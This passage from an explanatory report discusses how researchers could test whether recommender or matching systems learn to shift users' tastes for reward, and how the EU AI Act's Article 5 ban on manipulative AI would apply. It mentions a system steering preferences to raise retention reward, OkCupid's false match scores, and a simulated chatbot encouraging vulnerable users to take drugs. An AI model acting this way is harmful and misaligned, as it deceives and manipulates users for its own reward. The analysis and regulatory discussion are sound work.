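Such an effect would show that the system influences people, but not that it has learned to do so for reward. To test that, researchers could also compare a myopic learner with one trained to maximise retention over a year, giving both the same profiles to choose from. The evidence for learned influence would be stronger if the retention-trained learner moved tastes further in the direction that raised its reward, and did so more as training went on.

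The test would need many cities. Suppose the share of people choosing an older partner varies between cities with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each group has ten cities. The standard error for comparing two groups is 5 × √(2/10), or about 2.2 points. For the extra effect of influencing both sides, the standard error is 5 × √(4/10), or about 3.2 points, so an effect of less than about 6 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Comparing each city with its own results before the test would reduce this error, but small platforms still couldn't run such a test alone.

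### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Besides the disclosure duties it places on labour platforms, the European Union bans some kinds of AI influence outright. Article 5 of its AI Act covers systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", in the words quoted by Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Using such a technique is not enough to break this rule. The system must also:

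- have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made
- cause significant harm to them or to someone else, or be reasonably likely to.

Another rule in the same article bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It too applies only if the AI materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

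A company could break the first rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, because an effect is enough. This matters for systems that discover methods of influence by trial and error, though it is less clear when a technique nobody designed counts as "purposefully" manipulative. Harm to other people also counts. In the four-person market, persuading m1 and w2 deprives m2 and w1 of the partners they wanted, and that loss could count if it were serious enough.

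Most of platforms' steering would probably fall outside the ban. A ride-hailing bonus with clear terms isn't deceptive, and neither is a list that puts the most likely matches first. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. OkCupid's false scores look much more like a deceptive technique, but a few disappointing conversations might not count as significant harm. A chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs, as one did in simulation, would come closer to meeting all the conditions.

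The Act refers to behaviour and decisions, not tastes, so a slow change in what someone wants would matter only if it distorted a decision and met the other conditions. A regulator would also have to establish what the person would otherwise have decided, which again requires a baseline. A randomised test could provide evidence about a platform's users as a group, but proving what any one of them would have done would be harder.

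On 4 February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on the ban. According to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory, they are not binding, and they explain that the ban also helps to prevent harmful AI-driven advertising. The prohibitions had applied since 2 February 2025, but according to a report published by the Council of the EU, the rules on enforcing them start to apply on 2 August 2026. That has left little time for decisions on where persuasion becomes manipulation. The Digital Omnibus amendments added further prohibitions from 2 December 2026, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the 2025 guidelines do not cover them.
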